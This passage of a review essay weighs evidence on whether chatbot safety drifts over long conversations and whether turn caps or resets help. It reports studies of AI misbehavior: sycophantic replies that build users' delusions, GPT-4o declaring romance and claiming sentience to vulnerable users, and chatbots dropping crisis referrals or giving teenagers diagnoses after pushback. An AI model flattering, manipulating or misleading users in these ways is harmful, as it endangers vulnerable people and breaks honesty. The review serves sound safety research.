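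Li and colleagues found something closer to a steady increase in hazard when users tried to talk a model out of a correct answer. They used 700 exam-style questions on 39 subjects, and the users' tactics ranged from mild doubt to false claims of expert opinion. The nine models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The study measures how long a model keeps giving the correct answer, not harmful conduct.

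In a held-out set of 140 conversations, 88 failed within eight rounds, at round 5.7 on average. If conversations that had not yet failed faced the same risk in every round, the same number of failures would have come at about round 3.9 on average. Differences in difficulty would make that average even earlier, because the hard conversations would fail first. The risk in this set therefore probably rose over the eight rounds, and Li and colleagues also describe the risk as accelerating.

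He and colleagues, by contrast, could describe how models responded to repeated challenges with a fixed probability of switching from a right answer to a wrong one. Their user repeated the same challenge, while the users in Li and colleagues' test changed tactics. That may explain the difference, because the content of the follow-ups strongly affected when models failed.

To measure this effect, Li and colleagues converted each user message into a vector that represents its meaning and calculated

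change from the last message = 1 − cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

This measure is 0 when two messages point in the same direction and about 1 when they have little in common. Abrupt changes were associated with a much higher hazard of failure in the next reply, with an estimated hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. Li and colleagues also reported that the total change accumulated over a conversation had a "protective" effect, but only conversations that survive can accumulate much change. They used the same measurements to build a monitor that warns of likely failures. For premise 1, these findings mean that two conversations of equal length can carry very different risks at the next turn, a difference that a turn count doesn't capture.

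### Experiments without a lasting rise

The idea that drift builds up with length predates these studies. Kenneth Li and colleagues (a different group) reported in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) that chat models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds. It was natural to extrapolate that drift would steadily worsen as conversations grew longer.

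The stable level that Dongre and colleagues found counts against that extrapolation. They compared the probabilities that the model under test gives to each possible next word, q, with those of their reference model, GPT-4.1, p. The distance between the two at turn t is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(t) = sum over possible words y of q(y) × log[q(y)/p(y)],

which is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as they disagree.

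In the first of two tests, the model had to keep rewriting a passage as exactly three bullet points in formal academic prose of 100 to 200 words. Over eight turns, the user made requests that conflicted with these rules, such as asking for a more conversational tone or a personal anecdote. The second test used τ-bench, a simulation of customer service for shops and airlines. The researchers measured the model that played the customer, so this test provides little evidence about drift in assistants. It does suggest that simulated users can stray from their assigned goals, which is a reason for some caution about every experiment that depends on them.

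To find out whether divergence was accumulating, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to its change from one turn to the next:

D(t + 1) − D(t) = a + b × D(t) + noise.

If b is negative, high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise, and the expected change is zero at −a/b. They estimated this level at 14.8 for Llama-3.1-70B and 20.4 for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, with slopes of −1.05 and −1.43. The slope would be −1 if each turn's divergence varied around a fixed average, independently of the turn before. The data therefore show no sign that drift in one turn increases drift in the next. But eight turns are too few to reveal a slow rise like the one Salmani and Lewis measured between the sixth and the 51st reply.

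Even a perfectly stable divergence would be weak evidence that harm is stable, because harmful replies are rare and a large relative increase in them hardly changes this measure. Suppose the reference model would give a harmful reply once in 1,000 attempts, and the tested model's rate rises from that level to once in 20. This fiftyfold increase could add as little as about 0.15 to the divergence, which could go unnoticed in these experiments. The average divergences in the customer-service test were between 5.8 and 6.9, and in the rewriting test the typical scatter around the fitted line was 1.3 for one Llama model and 4.3 for the other.

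The reference model reads the same conversation, so if a manipulative user pushes both models toward the same bad answer, their predictions shift together and the divergence between them does not change. Divergence can also settle at a level where the replies are poor. In the customer-service test, divergence was stable, but the replies received average grades below 3 out of 5 from a separate model.

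Dongre and colleagues distinguish *context drift*, the loss of relevant information from a conversation, from *alignment drift*, a departure from intended policies or values. They studied the first and left safety-critical settings to future work. They also found that reminding the model of its goal usually lowered the divergence. Their results undercut the claim that models inevitably deteriorate without limit.

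A much longer test found no deterioration. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) gave a model 12 facts and rules at the start of a conversation, such as a project's code name. Every later user message contained 400 to 800 words of irrelevant or contradictory text, and the model had to summarize the session or answer a question that depended on the original facts. DeepSeek's model retained all 12 for 200 turns. GPT-4o retained all 12 until the researchers ran out of time at turn 142. A language model graded the replies for coherence, and the scores stayed between 8 and 10 out of 10.

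This counts against Microsoft's explanation that very long sessions confuse a model about what the user is asking, at least for simple recall in newer models. It is weaker evidence about conduct, because no one in the conversation was trying to obtain dangerous advice or win agreement with a delusion. The model also often restated the facts in its replies, so by turn 140 it could copy them from its previous answer instead of finding them at the far end of the context.

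A run without errors also doesn't rule out a small risk. If each result came from a single conversation and errors were independent, 200 turns without an error would still be compatible with a risk of up to about 1.5 percent per turn. At a constant risk of 0.2 percent per turn, about two out of three such runs would have no errors. Ma and Liu's result is good evidence against the kind of collapse that the Bing transcripts suggested, in which most long sessions eventually go wrong, but it isn't enough to detect a small rise in a small risk.

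### Chatbots of late 2026

Most of these experiments used models that their makers have since replaced. Two recent studies, both on mental health, cover current models, and only one of them shows even roughly how behavior changes with conversation length.

*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in September 2026, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. A scripted user mentioned suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion to contact a crisis line, a clinician or a trusted person. The user changed the subject to medieval history after ten refusals, or sooner if a reply contained no such referral. A small model from Mistral decided whether each reply contained a referral, and Grok 4.3 coded the rest of its content. On a sample of 100 replies, Grok's codes agreed with a human rater's on 91 percent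 of judgments.

All 2,550 conversations included a referral, nearly always in the first reply. The chatbots differed sharply in how long they kept referring after that. Eight of the 17 stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations, while 27 percent of all conversations still contained a referral after the tenth refusal. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 kept referring through 0.01 refusals and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. The pooled curve drops steeply and then flattens, mostly because it combines chatbots that stopped referring at once with chatbots that hardly changed. Neither group shows the gradual decline that would make a cap at, say, turn 20 attractive.

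Whether the drop is a failure at all is debatable. The table shows three of the study's measures for five of the chatbots.

| Chatbot | Conversations still referring after ten refusals | Replies during the refusals that asked about the user's safety | Conversations with a new referral after the change of topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 99.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0% | 97.0% | 82.7% |
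| ChatGPT default model | 0.0% | 98.4% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 83.5% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 76.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 fails at the second turn and Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never fails if a bad reply is one that lacks a referral, but the ranking reverses if a bad reply is one that doesn't ask about safety. Nepal and colleagues leave open how persistent a chatbot should be, though they consider it hard to justify dropping the subject after one refusal. Any exposure limit derived from such data would depend on which of these omissions is treated as the harm.

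The last column shows that over half of all conversations contained a new referral after the user changed the subject, although the earlier refusals were still in the context. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figure was 76 percent. This also matters for premise 1, because the behavior had not disappeared with length, and a different message from the user was enough to bring it back. Disclosures of an intention to act were far more likely to produce a renewed referral than passive wishes to be dead.

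In all five product lines with two versions in the study, the newer version stopped referring sooner, and in OpenAI's two lines the average number of refusals it sustained fell by about half. This is compatible with OpenAI's report of safer long conversations, since a reply can be safe without a referral. Because versions differ, a curve measured on one release may not hold for the next.

The other study, *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), has far more data but is less informative about timing. It covers 32,555 conversations of up to 20 turns between 18 chatbots and simulated users aged 13 to 17. GPT-5.6 Terra played the teenagers, following scenarios clinicians wrote. Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the chatbots against 22 safety criteria, such as recognizing indirect signs of suicide risk and avoiding diagnoses. The chatbots failed 43.3 percent of the applicable criteria by default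 and 24.9 percent when given a hidden instruction that the user was a teenager, with guidance on keeping teenagers safe.

These rates cover whole conversations and use the worst result when a scenario had several versions. A chatbot that behaved well for 19 turns and then gave a diagnosis would fail that criterion, as would one that gave it immediately. The rates are therefore closer to cumulative risk than to risk per turn.

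A few details do depend on a reply's position in the conversation. In one published transcript, a simulated 14-year-old repeatedly asked GPT-5.6 Luna to say "I love you". The chatbot declined in its first five replies, included the words as explicit role-play in the sixth, and wrote only those words in the tenth. By the fifteenth, it was again declining to claim love and apologized for blurring the boundary. In another, Claude Sonnet 5.5 held off on diagnosing a simulated 16-year-old with post-traumatic stress disorder until its seventh reply, when it said the condition was likely. Mock and colleagues chose these conversations to illustrate failures, so the transcripts show that late failures still happen in current models, but not how often.

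Their analysis of the chatbots' written reasoning shows the opposite trend. Nine of the models save the text they generate before replying. When the teenager had mentioned a warning sign that clinicians considered important, the reasoning treated it as a safety concern in 69 percent of opening turns, 79 percent of turns after a later partial disclosure, and 89 percent after a full one. Later turns gave the models more information. A model can therefore become more likely to recognize a risk during a conversation, even while it becomes less likely to hold a boundary.

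Mock and colleagues also ran matched versions of the same conversation. Once the chatbot set a limit, they copied the conversation and continued one copy with a teenager who accepted the limit and the other with a teenager who pushed back. Without the hidden instruction, pushing back raised the failure rate by 11.9 percentage points for help with substance misuse, 11.8 for mental health diagnoses and 9.7 for medication advice. Both copies had the same number of turns when they split, so length up to that point can't explain the difference.

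## Whether length causes the drift

A rise in risk per turn justifies a cap only if conversation length helps cause it. One way to check is to compare conversations of similar length on different subjects. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Assistant Axis* with the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They measured drift inside the models instead of asking a judge to rate the replies.

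While a language model writes, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called *activations*. Lu and colleagues told each model to play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and averaged its activations while it answered 240 questions in each role. They did the same while it answered in its normal character, and took the difference:

Assistant Axis = average activations as the default assistant − average activations across the played characters.

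A reply's position on the axis measures how assistant-like the model's activations were, which is only loosely related to harm. In one test, the researchers had a model answer an unrelated question in one of the roles and then asked it something harmful. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, which means position explained between 15 and 27 percent of the variation. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant end, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

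To see how position changes during a conversation, Lu and colleagues had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 play the user. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four subject areas. The models drifted only slightly when the user wanted help with coding or writing, but much further when the user was working through emotional problems or wanted to discuss the nature of AI. This happened in all three models tested, whichever model played the user. Fifteen turns of coding and fifteen turns of therapy count the same toward a cap, so the number of turns can't explain why the models drifted further in therapy.

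The researchers then tried to predict each reply's position from the meaning of the user message just before it. The message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation (R²) in position but only 10 percent of the variation in the change from the previous reply. If drift accumulated, with each message pushing the model a little further from its last position, the latest message would predict the change well and the position poorly.

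The low figure for change is roughly what one would expect if the latest message alone determined the model's position. Consecutive messages in a conversation tend to be similar, so the previous message will usually have put the model in almost the same position. By a rough calculation, a correlation of about 0.55 between the effects of consecutive messages would be enough to lower the figure to 10 percent.

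Lu and colleagues caution that the user's message depends on the conversation so far. Someone may describe a panic attack at turn 12 only because the previous 11 replies were warm. The conversation would then have caused the drift indirectly, by drawing out the message that produced it. The messages also came from four very different subject areas, so part of the 53 to 77 percent may only reflect which subject area a message came from, such as therapy for a message about grief.

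The models moved away from the assistant end when users demanded that they reflect on their own nature or describe what their experience is like, made emotional disclosures, or asked for writing in a particular author's voice. They stayed at that end when users gave them bounded tasks, asked technical questions or requested edits. A user who alternated between debugging and confiding would probably move the model back and forth, whatever the turn number. Lu and colleagues also tested *activation capping*, which holds the model's position within a normal range without limiting the conversation.

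### Long conversations among people who reported harm

Real users decide when to leave a conversation, unlike simulated users, who stop when the script ends. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some had answered a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organization. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o.

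The team read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for things that users or chatbots did, such as expressing romantic interest or claiming that the chatbot was sentient. Gemini 3 Flash then applied the codes to every message. It agreed with the majority of human raters on 77.9 percent of a test sample. Once the researchers corrected for chance, it agreed with the majority about as well as the raters agreed with one another.

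The median conversation had 14 messages, or about seven turns, while the mean was about 82. Conversations longer than the median must therefore have contained more than 90 percent of the messages. Each person had about 250 conversations on average, so what happened to them spanned more than one sitting.

Moore and colleagues tested which kinds of messages predicted that a conversation would go on longer. Their outcome was the logarithm of the number of messages remaining, and they controlled for each message's relative position in the conversation. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, it was more than 50 percent longer.

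This is compatible with the content of a conversation affecting its length. A user who believes the chatbot loves them has a reason to keep talking, and the conversation grows long because it has already gone wrong. A cap would then end the conversation only after the damage had begun. Moore and colleagues say that such topics could promote heavy use or result from it.

The regression can't show whether romance lengthens conversations, length produces romance, or loneliness produces both. A message halfway through a 100-message conversation has 50 messages after it, and one halfway through a 200-message conversation has 100. Once relative position is fixed, a remainder twice as long means a conversation twice as long. The finding is therefore only that romantic messages tend to occur in long conversations, which would be true under all three explanations.

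An invented example shows how this could mislead someone choosing a cap. Suppose one conversation in ten is romantic, lasts 100 turns and has a 5 percent chance of a bad reply at every turn. The other nine last 10 turns each, with a 0.5 percent chance per turn. The overall rate of bad replies rises from about 1 percent at turn 5 to 5 percent at turn 50, although the risk never changes within any conversation. A cap of 10 turns would not prevent any bad replies if the romantic users continued in new conversations.

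These logs also cannot be used to estimate the risk at any given length. All 19 people reported harm, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. To learn how dangerous a 200-turn conversation is, we would also need the 200-turn conversations that ended well, and people who had those had no reason to join the study. The sample is good evidence of what harmful conversations contain, and it shows that some are very long.

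### The healthy worker survivor effect

Researchers who study workplace hazards have a similar problem with long-term workers. Workers in declining health cut their hours, change jobs or leave, so those who remain are healthier than average. This is the *healthy worker survivor effect*. *Unstable hours, unequal health* explains that it creates a loop in which exposure affects health, health affects employment, and employment determines further exposure. Ordinary statistical adjustment can fail when such a loop exists.

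The effect usually makes a hazard look milder than it is. According to *Metalworking fluids and cancer mortality in a US autoworker cohort (1941–2015)*, the workers least susceptible to an exposure stay longest and so accumulate the most of it. The effect can even make a harmful exposure look protective. Offshore oil workers have had to renew a medical certificate every two years since 1990, and they can lose it because of conditions such as high blood pressure, which may raise the risk of kidney cancer. *Occupational exposures and kidney cancer among 25 000 male offshore petroleum industry workers* warns that the people at highest risk may therefore end up with the least exposure.

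The "protective" effect that Li and colleagues reported for accumulated change between user messages may be a result of this kind. They defined accumulated change as a running sum:

accumulated change at round t = change at round 2 + change at round 3 + … + change at round t.

Accumulated change stops growing at the first wrong answer, when a conversation leaves the study. Suppose each new message adds 0.5 and each round has the same 20 percent risk of failure. A conversation that fails in round 2 has accumulated 0.5, and one that lasts all eight rounds has accumulated 3.5. Accumulated change would then predict survival perfectly, even though it has no effect on survival.

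Li and colleagues argue that the protective effect is not a statistical artifact, because it appears in two kinds of model. The first compares conversations that have reached the same round, which rules out the simplest form of artifact. But conversations that have already withstood several abrupt changes are probably more robust to begin with, even after adjusting for the AI model and the broad difficulty of the question. The second model predicts how long each conversation lasts from summaries of change over the whole conversation, and estimates that accumulated change multiplies survival time by 1.4 to 2.6. Unless those summaries adjust for length, longer conversations will show more accumulated change partly because they lasted longer.

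The paper describes its high-risk group as the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated change. That group had a median survival of 4.2 rounds, compared with at least 7.8 in the low-risk group, which is the opposite of what we would expect if accumulated change were protective. The description may be a mistake, however. The medians vary with the statistical model, which suggests that the groups were based on predicted risk. Either way, the study gives little reason to think that a long conversation makes a model more resistant to drift.

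In chat logs, the bias can make the risk look too low or too high. Users may give up after useless or offensive replies, so the late turns come from conversations that were going well and the risk looks too low. It looks too high if flattery or declarations of love keep users talking, because conversations that were going badly are then overrepresented in the late turns. Even in *The Assistant Axis*, the average at each turn includes only the conversations that lasted that long.

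Adding conversation length to a regression won't solve this. *Confounding and the healthy worker survivor effect*, a review of research on medical radiation workers, found that 3 of 16 studies tried to correct for survivor bias, all by adjusting for length of employment. According to the review, this is not enough, because earlier exposure influences how long people stay in the job. Likewise, earlier replies in a conversation influence whether the user sends another message.

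### How earlier turns could change a reply

The oldest explanation for drift is that the initial instructions lose influence. When a model writes a word, it gives each earlier piece of text a weight, and the weights add up to one, so adding text tends to reduce the instructions' share. If the weights were equal, 500 words of instructions would get half of the total after 500 words of conversation and 5 percent after 9,500. Real models don't weight words equally, but Kenneth Li and colleagues measured a strong decline in the weight given to the instructions and proposed that this caused the drift they had found.

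They also devised *split-softmax*, a method that increases the weight on the instructions while the model writes. It balanced stability and performance better than two alternatives. This supports their hypothesis, although the extra weight might help even if the drift had another cause. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) still describes attention decay as a hypothesis, and cites newer work by Robinette and colleagues in which compliance with instructions fell with length across several types of model.

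If dilution were the main cause, harmless extra turns should be enough to produce drift. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) tested this with seven models, which wrote research proposals from briefs with five to eight hard constraints. They wrote either in a single turn or over six turns with a user who wrote only "Continue" or who kept asking for more novelty, a stronger design or another component. On a scale from 0 to 4, average adherence to the constraints was 3.77 after a single turn, 3.66 after the "Continue" turns and 3.45 after the repeated requests for changes.

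The small drop after neutral turns may not be real. In that condition, GPT-5.4 judged Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the seven models, and scored its proposals 0.81 points lower than the judge used for the single-turn figure did. This difference alone would lower the average by about 0.12. When the same judges scored both the pressure and neutral conditions, pressure reduced adherence by about 0.33 compared with neutral turns.

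Kruthof also asked the models to restate the constraints during the conversation, and they did so almost perfectly even as their proposals departed from them. Under one judge, the share of pressured conversations in which this happened ranged from 7.9 percent for GPT-5.4 to 93.4 percent for Llama-3.3-70B, though most of the departures stretched a constraint without clearly breaking it. This is strong evidence against forgetting but weaker evidence against dilution, because asking a model to restate the constraints draws its attention back to them. The test was also short, at six turns.

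A second possibility is that models imitate their own earlier replies. Training teaches a language model to predict how a text continues, so a transcript full of mistakes will plausibly continue with more. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with simple arithmetic. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, named a word at every turn and asked for the running total. They then replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen proportion of errors.

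Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the proportion of planted errors in earlier answers rose, although the number of turns stayed the same. Larger models were no less prone to this. But accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when every earlier answer was correct, so length also had some effect. Models that reason before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes, which makes the result less worrying for current assistants, at least in arithmetic.

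Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran a similar experiment with less artificial tasks and newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. Users revealed a task piece by piece over several turns, which lowered scores by 0.14 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with giving the whole task at once. The researchers then replayed the same user messages but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". Scores rose by 0.027 on average, about a seventh of the loss.

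That average combines large gains and large losses. On tasks scored as pass or fail, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures. Scores rose by 0.22 on tasks that required calling software functions and fell by 0.13 on coding tasks, where the model presumably needed its earlier drafts. The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64 percent of them, at least one replacement improved the result, but most replacements changed nothing, and a reply's distance from the end hardly mattered. Some of the changes were probably due to chance, since when the researchers repeated selected replacements, all three runs gave the same kind of result only 72 percent of the time.

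In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found that in real conversations, one-sentence summaries of the assistant's earlier replies often worked as well as the full text. They also found that errors and quirks of style spread from one reply to the next. Simhi and colleagues' estimates of persistence also support imitation as an explanation. They found that when a model's behavior persists, its internal states change little from one reply to the next.

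A third possible mechanism is that user and chatbot reinforce each other, which, unlike dilution and imitation, requires the user to change. In Moore and colleagues' logs, within three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. These ratios partly reflect differences between users who had romantic conversations and users who did not.

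Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, turned this loop into a mathematical model. A user is unsure whether a claim is true and begins at 50 percent. In each round, she states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her current confidence in each side. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each with a probability of 3/5 of favoring the truth. An impartial reply reports one of them at random. A sycophantic reply reports or invents whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated. The user believes that every reply is impartial and updates her odds accordingly:

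new odds = old odds × 3/2 if the reply supports the claim, and old odds × 2/3 if it opposes it.

Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value. They counted how often the user became 99 percent sure of the wrong answer. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. The rate rose with sycophancy and reached one half when every reply was sycophantic. Restricting the chatbot to true statements and making the user aware of possible sycophancy each reduced the rate, but neither eliminated the problem.

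All of these conversations had the same length, so sycophancy explains the difference between them, and length only gives the false belief time to grow. In this model, an undecided user needs 12 more replies supporting the false belief than opposing it to reach 99 percent confidence, or odds of 99 to 1, because 1.5 to the power of 12 is about 130 and 1.5 to the power of 11 is only about 86. A cap of 10 rounds would therefore prevent all of these failures if the user began each conversation undecided. But her confidence builds up, and she takes it into the next conversation, while the chatbot is no more sycophantic in round 90 than in round 1. The model shows that this loop can mislead even a rational person, but it doesn't measure how often this happens to real people.

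The fourth mechanism is attraction to recurring states. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When both sides were copies of one model, the conversations began alike and then moved toward a region typical of that model. They reached much the same region when the researchers removed the debating roles or repeated the run. When different models debated, they influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku strongly shifted its partners toward its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

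Ko and Geiping also recount a more dramatic case from Anthropic, in which more than 90 percent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to bare symbols. Anthropic called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor would be consistent with the stable level of divergence that Dongre and colleagues found. It could also make a cap useful, if the cap ended conversations before the model usually reached a bad state. But these conversations are between models, and the region where they typically end is mostly a matter of style. A person with a practical task redirects the conversation in a way that a second copy of the model doesn't.

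### Experiments that separate length from content

These mechanisms predict different results when someone edits the context. Dilution implies that any text will do harm if there is enough of it. Imitation implies that replacing the model's bad replies should help even if the context stays equally long. If the trouble lies in the user's beliefs, clearing the context won't help at all. A clean test would send the same message to a model three times: with no history, after neutral padding, and after a real conversation of the same length as the padding. Then

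effect of length = rate of bad replies after padding − rate with no history,

effect of content = rate after the real conversation − rate after padding.

A reset removes the effects of both length and content from the next reply, so defenders of caps can accept that length has a small effect if content has a large one. But the number of turns would then be a poor guide to when a conversation should end, since two 30-turn conversations could contain very different things.

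*Is Length Really A Liability?* (Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni, 2026) measured how conversation length affects accuracy by putting the same 999 yes-or-no questions to three small models at turn 1, 6, 11, 16 or 21. When the earlier turns were procedural exchanges unrelated to the question, accuracy rose with length in all three models. It fell significantly only when the earlier turns nudged Qwen2.5-7B toward the wrong answer. In that case, the model's odds of a right answer over a wrong one fell by about a fifth between turns 6 and 21, and it became less likely to say that it didn't know.

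*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* also controls for length. In 264 conversations, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with either a single "Acknowledged" or that word repeated to match the original length. Scores rose by 0.069 with the single word and by 0.068 with the repeated word. The benefit therefore came from removing the content of the replies, and shortening the context added nothing measurable. However, the researchers matched length by word count, and the number of tokens (the units a model reads) still differed considerably.

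*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared a real coding session of 1,242 turns with meaningless filler text that had the same number of characters and the same turn structure. The researchers copied the session at 12 points and asked each copy 25 personal questions, such as which programming language it liked best. They then asked the same questions after the filler. In a fresh chat, the model would typically answer that it had no preferences, but after hours of coding it might name Python.

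Answers after the real session scored 0.72 lower on average than answers after filler, on a scale from 0 to 3 for how closely they kept to the usual assistant manner. The gap appeared at all 12 points, including the earliest. Seventeen of the 23 models in the wider comparison showed a gap of at least 0.3. Shuffled text from the session, or text from an unrelated one, had a comparable effect, so the cause seems to be real coding work in general rather than anything that happened in this session.

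This seems to conflict with the finding that coding conversations keep a model close to the assistant end of its axis, but Lu and colleagues measured replies to coding messages, while Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding with a personal question. The absence of a trend across the 12 points is also weaker evidence than it looks. Ding and colleagues give the context as about 30,000 characters, far less than a whole session of this kind. If they used about that much at every point, the later questions came further into the work but not after a longer context. Stating a favorite language is also very different behavior from encouraging a delusion.

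For harmful requests, the nearest equivalent is the experiment by Sun, Liu and Weng, in which harmless earlier tasks made models safer. Salmani and Lewis had no neutral comparison, but their simulated user was a copy of the assistant's model and had nearly the same amount of text before it. From about the 15th or 20th turn, at least half of the user's messages were still safe, while the assistant's replies were less safe and later became even less safe. Because the two contexts were about equally long, their length can't explain this difference, although a classifier may also treat requests and answers differently.

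So far, neutral length has clearly lowered performance only on Sinha and colleagues' arithmetic task, with models that answered without reasoning first. None of these studies padded a conversation with 50 or 100 harmless turns and then tested a current assistant with a user in crisis, which is the case that matters most for a cap.

All of these experiments edit text and leave out how people react. An experiment that randomly assigned conversation limits would include those reactions. A company could give each user a limit of 10, 20 or 40 turns, or no limit, and count bad replies in all of that user's conversations over the following month. Random assignment would make lonely or hostile users about equally common in every group. The company would have to keep counting people who stopped using the product, or survivor bias would return. *Unstable hours, unequal health* also tracks all its workers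 from the first interview, whether or not they stay in work.

None of the studies described here randomized conversation limits for real users. Microsoft's changes to Bing's limit apparently applied to all testers at once, so they don't substitute for a randomized test. A company that didn't want to interrupt anyone could instead pick turns at random, generate a second reply to the same message from an empty context, and have a judge compare the two without showing the second to the user. This would measure how the earlier text affects one reply, but not what the user might have written differently in a new conversation, which only randomized limits could reveal.

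## What ending a conversation removes and what carries over

Suppose a cap ends a conversation at turn 30, and the user has spent most of it on a theory he believes will change physics. A reset deletes the assistant's replies, so the model can no longer imitate its own earlier praise or build on a mistake it made at turn 9. It also deletes the user's framing, such as a request at turn 2 to treat the theory as proven, and the assistant's concessions, such as agreeing at turn 12 to leave out warnings. The new context starts with the developer's instructions, with no conversation after them.

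The context then starts to fill again, and some of the new text may come from the old conversation. Many assistants store notes about the user and insert them before he types anything. He may also paste in the last reply or a summary of the exchange. Even if he does neither, he still believes the theory, and his first message will probably reflect that. *Carry-over* is anything that reaches the new conversation in one of these ways. Premise 3, that a reset removes the cause of drift, fails to the extent that the product carries the cause over, and Premise 4 fails to the extent that the user carries it over.

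### Evidence that a fresh start helps

The best evidence for resets comes from an experiment on ordinary tasks. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 instructions, such as requests to write a function or solve a math problem, into small pieces that together contained the same information. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, scores were on average 39 percent lower when the task arrived in pieces than when it arrived whole. When the models received all the pieces in one message, they scored about 95 percent as well as on the original instruction, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

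They also tested two of the models to see whether restating the task within the old conversation would help. The table gives average scores, effectively the percentage of tasks solved, for four of the six kinds of task.

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction, in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All pieces listed in one message, new conversation | 90.9 | 84.4 |
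| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, then all pieces restated at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| One new piece per turn, repeating all earlier ones | 65.3 | 61.8 |

The second and fourth rows bear on premise 3. In both, the model gets the complete list of pieces in one message, but in the fourth its failed attempts are still in the context. GPT-4o failed in 40.9 percent of the piecemeal conversations, and restating the task at the end fixed about 43 percent of those failures. In a new conversation, GPT-4o solved 90.9 percent of all tasks. Even if these included every task it had already solved piece by piece, they must also have included at least 78 percent of the tasks it had failed. For GPT-4o-mini, restating the task fixed about 32 percent of the failures, and a new conversation would have fixed at least 69 percent.

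In the conference version of the paper, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) add that the restating message also told the model its earlier answers were wrong. The old text therefore hurt the model's performance even after a full restatement and a warning.

This is good evidence for resets but not for a turn cap, because the loss appears early. When the researchers split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces, both models became much less reliable at two pieces, and further splitting made little difference. The 2026 version cautions that these instructions were unusually complex, which may exaggerate the early drop. But the average instruction had three to five pieces, and most of the conversations fit within 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words. The models went wrong because they guessed at details the user had not yet given, proposed a full answer too soon and then relied on it. A user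 in that position should start a new conversation once they have explained everything, which might be at turn 4, so a 20-turn cap would come far too late.

The study also measures task performance, not safety. A faulty database query is a different kind of failure from encouraging a delusion, and the simulated user never pressed for anything the model should have refused. Laban and colleagues present the setup as a stress test, not as a measurement of natural conversation.

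In *ERGO*, Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025) tested automatic resets on the same tasks. At every turn, they measured the model's average uncertainty about the words it wrote. When that average rose sharply, the model rewrote all of the user's messages as a single prompt, and a new copy of the model answered that prompt without seeing anything else. With these resets, performance across five models averaged 56.6 percent above the piecemeal level.

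They also tried resetting after every five pieces, the closest these experiments come to a turn cap. On Llama 3.1 8B, these fixed resets raised accuracy by 26 percentage points on database tasks and 8.5 points on tasks that required calling software functions. Resets triggered by uncertainty raised it by 40 and 12.5 points. The database comparison is a little unfair, because the triggered version reset 96 times and the fixed one only 44, but on the function-calling tasks the triggered version did better with fewer resets. Fixed resets evidently help with this kind of work, at least for one small model on 50 questions per task.

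Khalid and colleagues reset conversations by keeping the user's words and discarding the model's, which makes sense when the user's words specify the task correctly. But if the user's framing causes the drift, a rewritten prompt would carry that framing into the new conversation in condensed form.

### Compaction

A product can shorten the context without ending the conversation. In *compaction*, software replaces older turns with a summary and keeps the recent ones. *MT-OSC*, by Singh, Tu and colleagues, describes a system that condenses the chat history automatically in the background. It is meant to avoid resending the full history, which soon fills the context window (the most text a model can read at once) and makes replies slower and more expensive.

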